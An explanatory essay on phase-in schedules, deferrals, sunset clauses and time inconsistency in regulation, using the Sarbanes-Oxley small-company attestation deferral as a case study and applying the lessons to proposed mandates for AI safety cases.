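# Phase-in schedules and staged stringency in regulation, and their use in AI safety case mandates

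## What is a phase-in schedule, and what can it stage?

A phase-in schedule is a set of dates, fixed in advance, on which a rule's requirements begin or tighten. Governments use one when firms cannot comply, or cannot comply cheaply, on the day the rule passes. Carmakers usually get several years' notice of a stricter exhaust standard. Banks got most of a decade to meet the capital requirements that regulators agreed on after the 2008 financial crisis. When a rule requires more at each date than at the last, the design is known as staged stringency.

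Lawmakers have recently begun to use phase-in schedules for artificial intelligence. Illinois enacted a law on the most advanced AI models in July 2026, and according to National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), many of its main duties start only in 2028, a year after the law takes effect. Some researchers and at least one large developer want to go further and have companies show that a model is safe enough before they train or release it. Nobody yet knows how to show this to the standard expected of an aircraft or a nuclear plant, so a law that required it would probably have to phase the requirement in.

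### Delays, exemptions and the clauses that separate them

Legal scholars count phase-ins as a kind of transition relief, which is anything a government does to soften a change in the law for people who had planned around the old one. Masur and Nash (2010) quote a list by the legal scholar Louis Kaplow that separates compensation, grandfathering and phase-ins. Huber (2011), in *Transition Policy in Environmental Law*, instead sorts American environmental rules by whether they give relief in money or in time, and puts every form of delay on one scale from a short postponement to a permanent exemption. His scale suits the subject better, because a firm's position on it can change after the law has passed.

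A *deferral*, at the mild end, postpones a duty that is still meant to apply later. According to the eCFR, one US federal rule on customer notices took effect on 13 November 2000 but gave firms until 1 July 2001 to comply, so that they could set up their systems. Some deferrals impose an *interim duty*, a lighter obligation for the meantime. For instance, existing hazardous-waste sites in the United States could keep operating under a relaxed standard until the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ruled on their permits.

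A *carve-out* is an exemption with no end date for a class of firms, products or activities, such as a bookkeeping rule that never applies to businesses with fewer than ten staff. *Grandfathering* keeps whatever already exists under the old rule, while anything new must meet the new one. For example, the owner of an old lawnmower may run it for as long as it lasts, however strict the standard for new mowers becomes. New members keep joining the class a carve-out protects, whereas a grandfathered class shrinks as old things wear out, though the two can look alike for years.

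When Congress set strict emissions requirements for new coal plants in the 1970s, it exempted existing ones, probably because many were due to retire. The new controls were expensive enough that owners kept the old plants running for decades instead of replacing them.

The coal plants' exemption could end through a *trigger*, an event that starts a duty in place of a calendar date. If an owner modified a plant, it had to meet the new standard. Berkeley, California, uses a simpler trigger, requiring energy and water improvements when an owner sells a home or spends $50,000 or more renovating it. Huber thinks triggers attract legislators because they make compromise easier, and fail for much the same reason, since the owner often controls the event and can put it off indefinitely. Owners, regulators and campaigners fought for decades over what counted as a "modification" of a coal plant. Giving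 an agency control of the trigger avoids the problem of owner control, but the agency can fall behind. The relaxed standard for hazardous-waste sites was to end when the EPA decided each permit, but thousands of applications piled up and the relaxed standard stayed in place for years.

The usual remedy is a *backstop date*, the latest date on which a duty starts even if its trigger has not occurred. If the coal rule had applied "on modification, or on 1 January 1990, whichever comes first", owners could have delayed compliance only until that date.

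Dates leave less to argue about than triggers do, but regulated parties can still miss them and legislators can postpone them. Under federal rules for underground storage tanks, owners of existing tanks had until 22 December 1998 to upgrade or close them, with fines of up to $11,000 a day for tanks that stayed in use. The US Government Accountability Office later estimated that more than a quarter of tanks still did not comply. The Clean Water Act required factories to meet a basic level of pollution control by July 1977 and a stricter one by July 1983, but in 1987 Congress moved the second date to March 1989.

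The last of these devices, the *sunset clause*, sets a date on which a law, agency or programme expires unless lawmakers renew it, as Knee Regulatory Research Center's *There Goes the Sun* (2026) defines it. For example, a police power might lapse after five years unless lawmakers vote to keep it. The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, distinguishes a sunset clause from a review clause, which requires only an evaluation and leaves the law in force whatever the result. In a phase-in, if lawmakers do nothing, a sunset on the rule ends the duty, while a sunset on the deferral brings the duty into force.

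### Five things a schedule can stage

A legislator can stage at least five parts of a rule: the start date, the level of the limit, the coverage, the strength of the proof required and the consequence of failure. Suppose a government adopts a rule in 2027 on soot from industrial boilers and stages all five.

| | From January 2028 | From January 2030 | From January 2032 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | New boilers begin | Existing boilers begin | No further group |
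| Limit (milligrams of soot per cubic metre) | 100 | 60 | 30 |
| Coverage (heat output) | 50 megawatts and above | 20 megawatts and above | 5 megawatts and above |
| Proof | Operator's own yearly reading | Yearly reading by an approved laboratory | Continuous monitor, which the laboratory audits |
| Consequence of failure | Written warning | $1,000 for each day over the limit | $10,000 a day, and closure after 60 days |

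For example, the owner of a 30-megawatt boiler that was already running in 2027 and emits 80 milligrams owes nothing in 2028, because the boiler is exempt both as an old boiler and as a small one. Both exemptions end in 2030. The boiler is then 20 milligrams over the limit, which costs the owner $365,000 for a full year. A cheap filter that cuts emissions to 50 milligrams would be enough until 2032, while a better one that cuts them to 30 would keep the boiler compliant permanently. The owner's choice depends largely on whether he expects the 2032 limit in the last column to take effect.

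The five rows also interact. A limit of 30 checked by one reading a year, on a day the operator chooses, may restrain a plant less than a limit of 60 that is monitored continuously. So a government can stick to every date and number in the second row and still end up with a weak rule if it leaves the proof or the penalty at its 2028 setting.

It can also cancel one row of the schedule for one group. If the minister cancels the drop in the threshold from 20 megawatts to 5 in 2031, owners of the smallest boilers, who had expected to start the next year, never have to comply. Their deferral becomes an exemption, while the rest of the schedule stands. Roughly the same thing happened to small companies under the audit rule of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 US law on corporate accounts.

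AI laws already use several of the elements in these rows. The third row depends on a *coverage threshold*, the figure above which a firm or product falls under the rule. Under California's law, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), a frontier developer is one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, and the heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Illinois uses the same revenue figure. It requires yearly independent audits from 2028, or within 90 days of a company's crossing the threshold if that is later, and its maximum penalty rises from $1 million for a first violation to $3 million for later ones. The main duties in both states are frameworks, reports and, in Illinois, audits, with no obvious counterpart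 to a limit measured in milligrams.

### What a safety case is

Under an ordinary safety rule, the regulator specifies what a firm must do, and an inspector checks that the firm has done it. When a regulator requires a *safety case*, it instead sets a goal, and the firm writes a structured argument, supported by evidence, that its system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and industries from healthcare to carmaking have since adopted them.

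A safety case usually has three layers: claims, arguments and evidence. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) also adopts this structure. For a lift, the top claim might be that it can carry eight people safely in this building. The argument is that the lift can fall only if the cable and the brake both fail, and that either will hold the full load alone. The evidence is the load tests and maintenance records. A real case divides the top claim into smaller claims, each with its own argument, and can run to hundreds of pages.

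An invented case for an AI model, cut down to three lines, might read:

- Claim: this model, available only through the company's own chat service, does not give an untrained person substantial help in making a biological weapon.
- Argument: the work includes laboratory steps that defeat untrained people, and the model cannot guide anyone through them even with its safeguards off.
- Evidence: in a trial with harmless substitutes, 100 volunteers who used the model completed those steps no more often than 100 who had only a search engine.

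Researchers call this an inability argument, because it rests on what the model cannot do. A person or body called the *assessor* then reviews the case and must be free to reject it. An assessor might find that 100 volunteers are too few to reveal a small effect, or that the testers made little effort to draw out the model's capabilities. The claim also covers only the chat service, so the company would need a new case before it let anyone download the model.

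The middle layer is the easiest to leave out. Feakins and colleagues object to a published framework in which the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack rests directly on test results. An assessor can see that the developer ran tests, but is given no reason to think that those tests establish the claim. They also object more broadly that AI researchers have borrowed the name "safety case" but dropped much of the method. In aviation or nuclear power, work on the case begins with the first design decisions and continues until the system is retired, whereas most work on AI has concentrated on release. An engine is safe to fly because of how its makers designed and built it, and the final tests are one part of the evidence. They warn that without that history, a safety case can become "paper safety", a document meant to approve a decision the firm has already made.

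*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop as well as to deploy. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) said that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement-learning run (training by trial and reward) continues. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and from there to the public.

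The assessors in OpenAI's guidelines are internal to the company. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report on the guidelines, describes a review by several senior executives, including a research head, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the training run. The executives in charge of the run also answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. This gives them a reason to take it seriously, but it also seems to make some of the same people responsible for both the safety case and the decision on it. A law would presumably give at least one of the vetoes to someone else.

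### Why proof of safety is harder to stage than a limit

The boiler rule can lower its limit from 100 to 60 to 30 because soot can be measured. In 2028 the owner knows how far he is from the 2032 limit, and an inspector can check with an instrument. A safety case has no single number that a regulator could tighten in this way.

The most obvious quantity for a safety case mandate to stage is the maximum acceptable probability of catastrophe, but nobody can measure that probability directly from a model. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote in 2024 that a safety case should ideally conclude with a bound on the chance of catastrophe from training or deploying a system. A law could accept a bound of 1 in 1,000 in its first year and require 1 in 100,000 in its fifth. But Anthropic also thought a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety was probably infeasible. The figure would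 come from the developer's own argument, so the assessor would still have to judge that argument.

The standard way of calculating risk, which combines the probability of a harm with its severity, does not help much either. Feakins and colleagues point out that if the harm is the end of human civilisation, the severity looks infinite, so any probability above zero gives an infinite risk. A model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing that harm then gets the same risk rating as a model with a one-in-a-billion chance. British safety law avoids this problem through the principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", which lets a firm stop once further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the gain. This standard is workable, but what counts as practicable is a matter of judgement and will change as techniques improve, whatever dates the legislature chose.

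A regulator can raise the *evidentiary demand*, which covers what a firm must show, how strong the proof must be, and who must check it. These three don't necessarily rise together, and there is no way to convert one into another. Suppose one developer examines two dangers and has outsiders run the tests, while another examines six with its own staff. A regulator writing a schedule has to decide which developer is further along. Other industries grade their demands using safety integrity levels, which set how much risk reduction a system needs. Feakins and colleagues see a possible analogue in the capability levels that AI companies set for themselves, though these come from voluntary commitments, while safety integrity levels are usually based on industry standards. Whether levels of assurance for AI could serve as the steps of a schedule is still an open question.

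Defining stages of stringency in advance can conflict with the purpose of a safety case. Feakins and colleagues criticise a proposal to turn safety-case arguments into hard standards, because they say the method exists to let each firm build its case around its own design and revise it as the firm learns. They have a point, since a fixed list of tests encourages firms to focus on passing the tests. But firms cannot prepare for a requirement that nobody has stated, and a law that requires only "a stronger case by 2030" sets a date without specifying what the stronger case must show.

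The regulated technology can also change. A boiler built in 2032 will be much the same as one built in 2028, but an AI model of 2032 will presumably be able to do things that its predecessor could not. Once a model can guide a novice through those laboratory steps, the inability argument above no longer works, and the developer needs a different argument, about safeguards or monitoring, with different evidence. The task becomes much harder even though the law is the same. OpenAI similarly treats safety cases as something to build towards because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

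The same reasons for giving developers time also make it hard to end that time. If a filter is late, the regulator can ask the manufacturer when it will ship, but if a method for proving safety is late, the developer can truthfully say that the science is not ready, and may be able to say so again at the next deadline. Extensions have a poor record of prompting early compliance. *Other examples of extending transitional periods*, from New Zealand's business ministry (MBIE), reviewed earlier extensions in other areas of the country's law and found that they "delayed compliance until just before the new deadline". The sample was small, and none of the cases closely matched the vehicle rule the ministry was considering, but Huber gives reasons to expect the pattern elsewhere. Firms that expect relief have less reason to plan ahead, and each missed deadline makes the next one less believable.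 The problem is how to give firms enough time to prepare without the extra time becoming an exemption.

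## When is a gradual schedule better than an immediate rule?

A phase-in is better than an immediate rule if waiting saves firms more than the continuing harm costs, and if the wait actually ends on the date in the law.

### What waiting can save

Complying quickly usually costs more than complying slowly. If every factory in a country has to fit a filter in the same year, the owners bid for the same few installers, pay overtime and close production lines at inconvenient times. Suppose ten factories need refitting, and the bill for a year, in millions of dollars, is the square of the number refitted that year. Refitting one factory in a year then costs $1 million, while refitting all ten costs $100 million. Suppose too that crews do the work at the start of each year, and that every factory still waiting does $2 million of harm a year.

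| Schedule | Refitting ($ million) | Harm while waiting ($ million) | Total ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten in the first year | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Five a year for two years | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Four, then three, then two, then one | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Two a year for five years | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| One a year for ten years | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The slowest schedule is no better than refitting every factory at once. The cheapest schedule starts immediately and completes most of the refits early, so this argument does not support a schedule that starts with a token step and leaves most of the work to the end. The best schedule also depends on how much harm the factories do while they wait. If each waiting factory did more than $18 million of harm a year, the owners should refit all ten in the first year. Economists have estimated a similar trade-off for bank capital rules.

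The argument for a gradual schedule holds for only some kinds of rule. In *Setting the Initial Time-Profile of Climate Policy*, Williams (2012) studied pollution rules when it is costly for firms to change their equipment. Holland (2012), in *Comment on "Setting the Initial Time-Profile of Climate Policy"*, explains that Williams found a limit on quantity, such as a cap on emissions, does the most good when it tightens over time, while a price on emissions should apply in full from the start, and perhaps begin high and then fall.

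In the factory example, an owner of all ten who had to pay $2 million a year for each one still waiting would face the totals in the last column, and would choose the four-three-two-one schedule without any help from the government. A cap removes that choice, so the government has to build the right pace into the rule. A duty to submit a safety case before releasing a product is closer to a cap than to a price, because a firm without an accepted case may not release the product at all. The argument for phasing in therefore applies to safety case requirements.

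Holland argues that if the damage from each extra tonne of carbon rises as carbon builds up in the atmosphere, the right carbon price rises too, but the cost of changing equipment has the opposite effect. He concludes that we cannot tell from theory alone whether to phase in a carbon tax.

Firms that already own safety equipment may warrant different treatment from new firms, as Shavell (2008) argues in *On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering*. In one of his examples, a firm has a safety device that holds the risk of an accident at 7 per cent, and a new device costing $20,000 would cut the risk to 5 per cent. If an accident would do $700,000 of harm, the new device would reduce expected harm by only $14,000, so the firm should keep the old one. A new firm has no device, so its $20,000 buys the whole reduction in risk. It may therefore be right to require the new device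 of new firms and exempt the existing firm.

The exemption becomes harder to justify as the old device ages. If it needs $9,000 of upkeep, replacing it costs only $11,000 more than keeping it, and the firm should switch. Renovation can also weaken the case for an exemption. In another of Shavell's examples, a better device costs $22,000 and prevents $27,000 of expected harm, but installing it disrupts the factory at a cost of $8,000, so the change is not worth making. It becomes worthwhile if the factory is closing for building work anyway and the disruption costs only $1,000. This is the reasoning behind rules that impose a duty when an owner modifies a plant.

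It also explains why Shavell objects to the open-ended exemption for old American power plants. The plants become more expensive to maintain and pollution controls improve, so he would limit how long the exemption lasts or require evidence for continuing it. He is less concerned about exempting a house that stands too close to the road under a new zoning rule, because moving the house will always be expensive.

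None of this applies to precautions that a firm has to repeat from scratch. Checking a tank for leaks three times a week costs the same whether or not the firm did it last year, so old and new firms should meet the same standard. But Shavell counts training, procedures and reporting systems as lasting investments. A safety case probably involves both kinds of precaution, because a testing laboratory lasts but much of the testing has to be done again for each new model.

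A shortage of assessors can justify a schedule even when firms are ready. Suppose 600 firms must have a safety case reviewed, and 40 qualified assessors can each review five a year, or 200 in total. If the duty starts for everyone at once, the last firms wait three years or the assessors rush. Starting with the 200 most dangerous firms would avoid the queue. Holland lists developing regulatory capacity among the reasons for phasing in that Williams's model doesn't cover. But a deferral that covers every firm may end with the same 40 assessors, because few people will train to assess safety cases if they doubt that the duty will ever start.

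The prospect of learning more about a risk is a weaker reason for a lenient start than it may seem. Shavell considers a regulator who knows only that an accident would do between $100,000 and $1 million of harm, and who will learn the true figure before the next period. If the precaution requires repeated effort, the regulator should base the first standard on the average, $550,000, and correct it later. If the precaution is a lasting device, the first standard should be stricter, because the device will often stay in use and keep reducing risk. In both cases, the regulator should set a standard immediately rather than wait for the true figure. Waiting makes more sense when nobody yet knows how to comply, which is closer to the situation with AI safety cases. Even then, firms learn mostly by trying, so they may learn very little during a deferral if nobody writes a safety case.

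### How expected relief changes what firms do

All these savings depend on firms using the time to prepare. In *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions*, Kaplow (1986) argued that the risk of legal change is much like any other business risk, and that markets generally handle it better than governments do. According to Adler's *Legal Transitions*, the article's two central points are that relief weakens the incentive to anticipate desirable changes in the law and that insurance can cover the remaining risk.

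Kaplow's later *Transition Policy* (2003) explains the first point using flood relief. If the government pays for half of any flood damage, people build too much on land that floods, because they ignore the half they will not pay for. Similarly, the prospect of a ban without relief discourages a manufacturer from investing heavily in a product that may turn out to be dangerous. If the manufacturer expects relief, it invests more, and there is more to lose when the ban comes.

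Kaplow counts delay as a form of relief and ranks it below the alternatives that give the same amount of relief. If the government compensates the makers of a dangerous product, it can stop production at once. If it grandfathers them, only existing makers can continue producing. A delay usually lets new makers enter the market as well.

Kaplow also thinks it is often better to introduce a weaker rule immediately than the full rule late. The last steps towards the ideal standard usually add little net benefit, because by then the extra cost is almost as large as the extra benefit. Suppose the net benefit of each further step falls in a straight line and reaches zero at the ideal standard. A rule at 90 per cent of full strength then delivers 99 per cent of the net benefit, and one at half strength delivers 75 per cent. He roughly estimates that a delay long enough to give existing investors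 10 per cent relief loses about 10 per cent of the net benefit.

A safety case is harder to introduce at partial stringency, because one that examines half of the ways a system could fail might provide most of the protection of a full safety case or hardly any, depending on which half it covers.

Shavell thinks Kaplow's objection to relief holds only where firms pay for the harm they cause. Under a regulatory standard, he says, the firm must install the type of scrubber that the regulator prescribes, so the hope of a later exemption cannot tempt it to choose a worse one. And a well-informed regulator would grant exemptions only where replacing the old equipment is not worth the cost.

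This is a good answer for scrubbers, but it assumes that the regulator already controls the relevant behaviour and knows what replacement would cost. Shavell concedes that real regulation leaves some decisions uncontrolled, and that grandfathering could affect those. Firms' preparation for a new duty is mostly uncontrolled until the duty starts. For example, a regulator cannot fine a firm in 2028 for failing to hire the safety engineers it will need in 2030. Safety cases leave even more to the firm, which chooses its own methods and evidence. Kaplow's worry therefore seems more relevant to safety cases than Shavell's reply suggests, although Kaplow's basic analysis also assumes, generously, that the government's reforms are good.

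A known future date can also increase the activity that a rule is meant to reduce. Early truck purchases are the usual example. Suppose a new engine standard will add $12,000 to the price of a machine, and replacing an old machine a year early costs its owner $8,000 in interest and lost use. An owner who would have bought within 18 months after the deadline saves money by buying just before it, so sales rise before the deadline and fall afterward. If the machine lasts ten years, it runs to the old standard for all ten, even though the owner bought it at most 18 months early.

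Kaplow notes that this escape is especially large when purchases made before the date stay exempt. Combining a delay with grandfathering is therefore risky. A law that required safety cases only for AI models whose training began after a certain date would give developers a reason to start training before it. Smaller steps reduce the problem. If the engine standard added $3,000 at each of four dates, only owners within about four and a half months of replacing a machine would gain by buying early to avoid any one increase.

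### Why a government may not keep to its own date

Kaplow is concerned with relief that firms expect. People can expect relief even when the government promises there will be none. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the example of a flood plain where it would be best for nobody to build. The government announces that it will not build levees there, but people know that once enough of them have built houses, it will make sense to protect them. So they build houses, and the government then builds the levees.

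Economists call this problem time inconsistency. The best plan today includes a decision that will no longer look best when the time comes to make it. *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), which the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences wrote when the two won the Nobel prize in economics, stresses that the problem arises even when the government wants exactly what its citizens want and nothing unforeseen happens.

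The mathematics is short. Let *S* be social welfare, *x*₁ and *x*₂ what firms do in the first and second periods, and *π*₂ the policy in the second. A government that waits until the second period to choose *π*₂ balances two effects, the direct effect of the policy on welfare and its effect through *x*₂:

∂S/∂π₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂π₂) = 0

The best plan, chosen in advance, has a further term on the left-hand side:

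(∂x₁/∂π₂) × [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)]

The first factor measures how much firms' early decisions respond to the policy they expect later, and the bracket measures how much those decisions matter. For a deadline, *x*₁ is preparation. When the date arrives, no decision can change how much firms have prepared, so a government choosing then leaves the term out. Kydland and Prescott remark that such a policymaker is hard to fault, since he considers every future effect of his choice.

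Suppose each firm can prepare for a new rule for $3 million or comply in a rush for $10 million. A year without the rule does $5 million of harm per firm. The best outcome is for firms to prepare and for the rule to start on time, at a cost of $3 million each. But if the date arrives and nobody is ready, enforcing the rule costs $10 million per firm and another year's delay costs only $5 million, so the government delays. Firms that foresee this don't spend the $3 million to prepare, and a year later the government faces the same choice.

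With many firms, it is also stable for all of them to prepare. If each firm expects the others to prepare, it expects the government to enforce the rule, and so it prepares too. The outcome then depends largely on what firms believe about one another. When there are only a few firms, it is harder to get them to prepare, because they can see that the government will give way if none of them does. There are few frontier AI developers, so a safety case law would probably face this problem.

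Governments do keep some promises of this kind. Once an inventor has made a discovery, the efficient policy is to let everyone copy it, yet few people would seriously propose cancelling patents for that reason. Kydland and Prescott use patents to show that governments should choose the rule that works best over time rather than the decision that looks best today. A government that sets many deadlines also has a reputation to protect. Kaplow similarly argues that a one-off seizure of private wealth looks attractive but damages investment for years because nobody trusts the government afterwards.

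A binding rule can still allow for bad luck. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* distinguishes rules that require the same action in all circumstances from rules that specify in advance how the action will vary with circumstances. A law might allow a single six-month extension if fewer than 20 assessors have qualified by a given date. Firms could not get the extension just by being unready, though they might still try to influence how many assessors qualify.

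### What a renewable deferral costs

Suppose a one-year deferral of a rule saves firms a one-time 2 units in costs, and the rule would prevent 1 unit of harm a year. If the deferral ends on time, society gains 1 unit. But if the government renews it at the end of each year with probability 0.8, its expected length is 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 years. The expected harm is then 5 units and the saving is still 2, so society loses 3 units on average.

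The deferral breaks even at a renewal probability of 0.5, where its expected length is two years. Above that, the losses grow quickly as the expected length rises to ten years at 0.9 and twenty at 0.95. A legislature that slightly underestimates the chance that its successors will renew the deferral can therefore greatly underestimate the losses.

The model leaves out any savings after the first year, which could be important if firms are still learning how to comply. With a renewal probability of 0.8, there are four renewals on average, so the deferral would break even if each one saved 0.75 units. But learning usually slows. If the saving halves each year, from 2 to 1 to 0.5, the expected total is about 3.3 units, well short of the 5 needed to break even. The model also omits the cost of enforcing a rule against firms that are not ready, which is why a government might renew. Some renewals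 are justified, because regulators may learn during the extra year that the rule would prevent less harm than expected.

Other omissions make the deferral look better than it is. The model holds the harm at 1 unit a year, but the harm from a fast-moving technology may grow. If it grows by 10 per cent a year, the expected harm is about 8.3 units instead of 5. The renewal probability may also rise above 0.8 as firms stop believing that the dates will be kept.

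Some deferrals never end, a possibility the model also leaves out. Suppose a one-year deferral has a one-in-ten chance of becoming permanent and otherwise ends on time. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, 1 unit of harm a year for ever is equivalent to 21 units today. The expected harm is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 21, or 3 units, which again exceeds the saving of 2. A one-in-twenty chance of permanence would cancel the whole gain from the deferral.

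## How did the Sarbanes-Oxley deferral for small companies become permanent?

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron, WorldCom and other large companies. The Act gave American public companies two duties concerning their financial controls, and most small companies have only ever had to meet one of them. Financial controls are the routines that keep a company's accounts accurate, such as a rule that the employee who approves an invoice may not also pay it. Section 404(a) requires managers to assess these controls every year and publish their conclusion. Section 404(b) requires the company's outside auditor to examine the controls too and sign an opinion, called an attestation, on the managers' conclusion.

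Suppose managers report that their controls work, but one bookkeeper can both add a new supplier and pay it. An auditor who has to attest to the controls should find and disclose this gap. Without 404(b), the auditor still checks the annual accounts, but shareholders must rely on the managers' own report about the controls.

Congress applied Section 404 to nearly every company that files annual reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), including small ones. It left the SEC to write the rules, and in June 2003 the SEC gave companies with a *public float* below $75 million a later start than larger ones. Public float is the market value of the shares that outsiders hold, so a company worth $100 million whose founder owns 40 per cent has a float of $60 million. Companies below the threshold are known as non-accelerated filers, because an earlier rule had brought forward the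 filing deadlines of larger companies only. They made up about 44 per cent of domestic companies at the end of 2005.

### Six extensions

Large companies began both duties with fiscal years ending on or after 15 November 2004. Small companies were due to start the following April, but the SEC postponed their date six times. The SEC's December 2006 release, *Internal Control Over Financial Reporting in Exchange Act Periodic Reports*, lists the dates up to then, and its 2008 and 2009 releases under the same title give the rest.

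The table also includes the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets standards for auditors, and COSO, a private committee that publishes a framework companies use to assess their controls. Each date applies to fiscal years ending on or after that day.

| SEC decision | Start of managers' report, 404(a) | Start of auditor's attestation, 404(b) | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
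| June 2003 (original rule) | 15 April 2005 | 15 April 2005 | Companies needed time, and the PCAOB had to set a standard for attestations |
| February 2004 | 15 July 2005 | 15 July 2005 | Auditors needed time to apply the PCAOB's new standard |
| March 2005 | 15 July 2006 | 15 July 2006 | COSO was preparing guidance for small companies, and an SEC advisory committee had begun to study them |
| September 2005 | 15 July 2007 | 15 July 2007 | COSO had not finished its guidance |
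| December 2006 | 15 December 2007 | 15 December 2008 | The PCAOB was revising its standard, and separate dates would spread the cost |
| June 2008 | In force | 15 December 2009 | The PCAOB had not finished its guidance on small-company audits, and the SEC wanted to study costs |
| October 2009 | In force | 15 June 2010 | The study had only just appeared, and many companies might not have prepared while waiting for it |

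Until 2009, the SEC granted each extension to give people time to finish or absorb a document. By the time each document arrived, the SEC was usually waiting for another. COSO published its guidance for small companies in July 2006, two months after the SEC and the PCAOB announced they would revise the auditing standard. The new standard arrived in July 2007, and the SEC then waited for guidance on applying it to small companies and for a study of whether it had reduced costs. The schedule had calendar dates, but in practice it depended on these documents, with no final date after which the SEC would stop waiting.

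It was reasonable to delay compliance for small companies until the PCAOB replaced its first auditing standard, which was expensive to apply. SEC staff later found that compliance costs fell significantly after the replacement, so small companies avoided the higher costs by waiting. This is a weaker defence of the two extensions that followed. Opponents of the 2008 extension pointed out that several studies of the costs already existed.

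In its October 2009 release, the SEC confirmed that all the steps it had been waiting for were complete. It extended the deadline anyway, largely because it feared that companies had not prepared. It also argued that a rushed start would cost them more. Kydland and Prescott described this problem, in which a government gives way because people expected it to and acted accordingly. Earlier deferrals had probably helped cause the lack of preparation that justified the last one.

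In *Management's Report on Internal Control Over Financial Reporting and Certification of Disclosure* (2005), its release on the March extension, the SEC warned small companies not to slow down their work. But Compliance Week reported that when SEC staff recommended another year's delay that September, they suggested companies could "avoid significant costs that may prove ultimately unnecessary". A finance director who read both statements would have had good reason to wait. The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds and other large shareholders, told the SEC in 2006 of anecdotal evidence that small companies had not used the earlier extensions to prepare. According to Foley & Lardner's *SEC Approves Another One-Year Extension for Smaller Companies*, SEC staff had also indicated before the 2008 extension that there would be no further extensions.

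### An interim duty without an auditor

Section 404(a) did take effect for small companies. The December 2006 release separated the two duties and required managers to report on their controls for fiscal years ending on or after 15 December 2007. The SEC expected this interim duty to give investors some information sooner and to let managers prepare gradually for the auditor. It also hoped to spread the costs, which had risen sharply for large companies in their first year of compliance.

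Several accounting firms asked whether managers would be more likely to miss or leave out serious weaknesses if no auditor checked their report. The SEC accepted that investors would get less assurance, and required companies to state in the report that no auditor had attested to it. It also let small companies "furnish" the report rather than "file" it, which removed one form of managers' liability for misleading statements, although the general rules against fraud still applied. The SEC did this because an auditor might contradict the managers a year later, when attestation began.

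In 2008 the California public employees' pension fund, CalPERS, and the accounting firm Ernst & Young argued that managers no longer needed this protection in their second year. The SEC kept it while small companies had no attestation duty, so each postponement of that duty also extended the lighter treatment of the interim one.

The interim reports gave little evidence of what the full requirement would achieve. In its 2009 release, the SEC acknowledged that some managers would wrongly conclude that their controls worked, and that some would assess them less carefully than if an auditor were also checking. A clean report from a small company could reflect either good controls or a lenient assessment, so investors who wanted attestation could not show which weaknesses it would have found. Small companies, meanwhile, could cite the bills that larger companies were already paying.

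### Who asked for more time

Law Journal Newsletters attributed the March 2005 extension partly to complaints from small companies and their advisers. It also described a report in which the American Electronics Association, a trade group, argued that the rules cost small companies a larger share of their revenue than they cost big ones.

The SEC received 36 letters on its plan for the December 2006 extension, and 35 broadly supported it. The supporters included associations of bankers, biotechnology companies and venture capitalists, and the federal Small Business Administration's Office of Advocacy. The largest accounting firms supported an extension too, though they stood to earn the fees for attestation. One of them, PricewaterhouseCoopers, objected to having the auditor's duty start later than the managers'. The Council of Institutional Investors sent the only letter that did not support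 the extension.

Letters on the 2008 extension were about evenly divided, which exaggerates the opposition because 49 of the 67 people and groups who wrote were students at the University of Wisconsin-La Crosse, and more than half of the students opposed the delay. The US Chamber of Commerce, community bankers and the Office of Advocacy supported the delay, while CalPERS and the Council of Institutional Investors opposed it. Small companies also had allies in Congress. In May 2007 the two senior members of the Senate's small business committee wrote to the SEC and the PCAOB about Section 404, and a House committee held a hearing on its costs that December.

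The letters do not prove that lobbying decided the outcome, because the SEC had its own reasons for each extension. But the imbalance is easy to explain, since a small company could estimate what an attestation would cost it the next year, while its shareholders each had a small stake in better controls and most had no association to write on their behalf. Every extension also gave the companies another year to make their case before any had to comply.

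### Congress ends the deferral by removing the duty

In October 2009 the SEC wrote that it did "not expect to further defer" the attestation duty. It granted no further extension, and the last one ran out on 15 June 2010. About five weeks later, President Obama signed the Dodd-Frank Act, which responded mainly to the 2008 financial crisis. Section 989G added a new Section 404(c) to Sarbanes-Oxley, which permanently exempts non-accelerated filers from attestation. The law firm Pillsbury explained at the time that the exemption took effect immediately and gave no relief from Section 404(a).

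The requirement had therefore formally been in force for a few weeks, but Congress removed it before any small company had to file an attestation. A small company whose fiscal year ended on 30 June had 90 days to file its annual report, so its first attestation would have been due in late September.

The SEC's promise did not bind Congress, which could still change the statute. Repealing the attestation requirement for small companies was easy at that point because they had not yet paid the set-up costs and investors had never received the attestations. Congress kept Section 404(a), which requires a managers' report and which small companies had followed for more than two years. This suggests that a duty is harder to repeal once companies have begun complying, though the comparison is imperfect because the managers' report was probably also the cheaper of the two duties.

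### How the exemption grew

Dodd-Frank also told the SEC to study how to reduce the burden of attestation on companies with a float between $75 million and $250 million. SEC staff reported in April 2011 that audit fees had risen steeply when Section 404 began but that costs had since fallen. They recommended no change in who had to comply and suggested making attestation more efficient.

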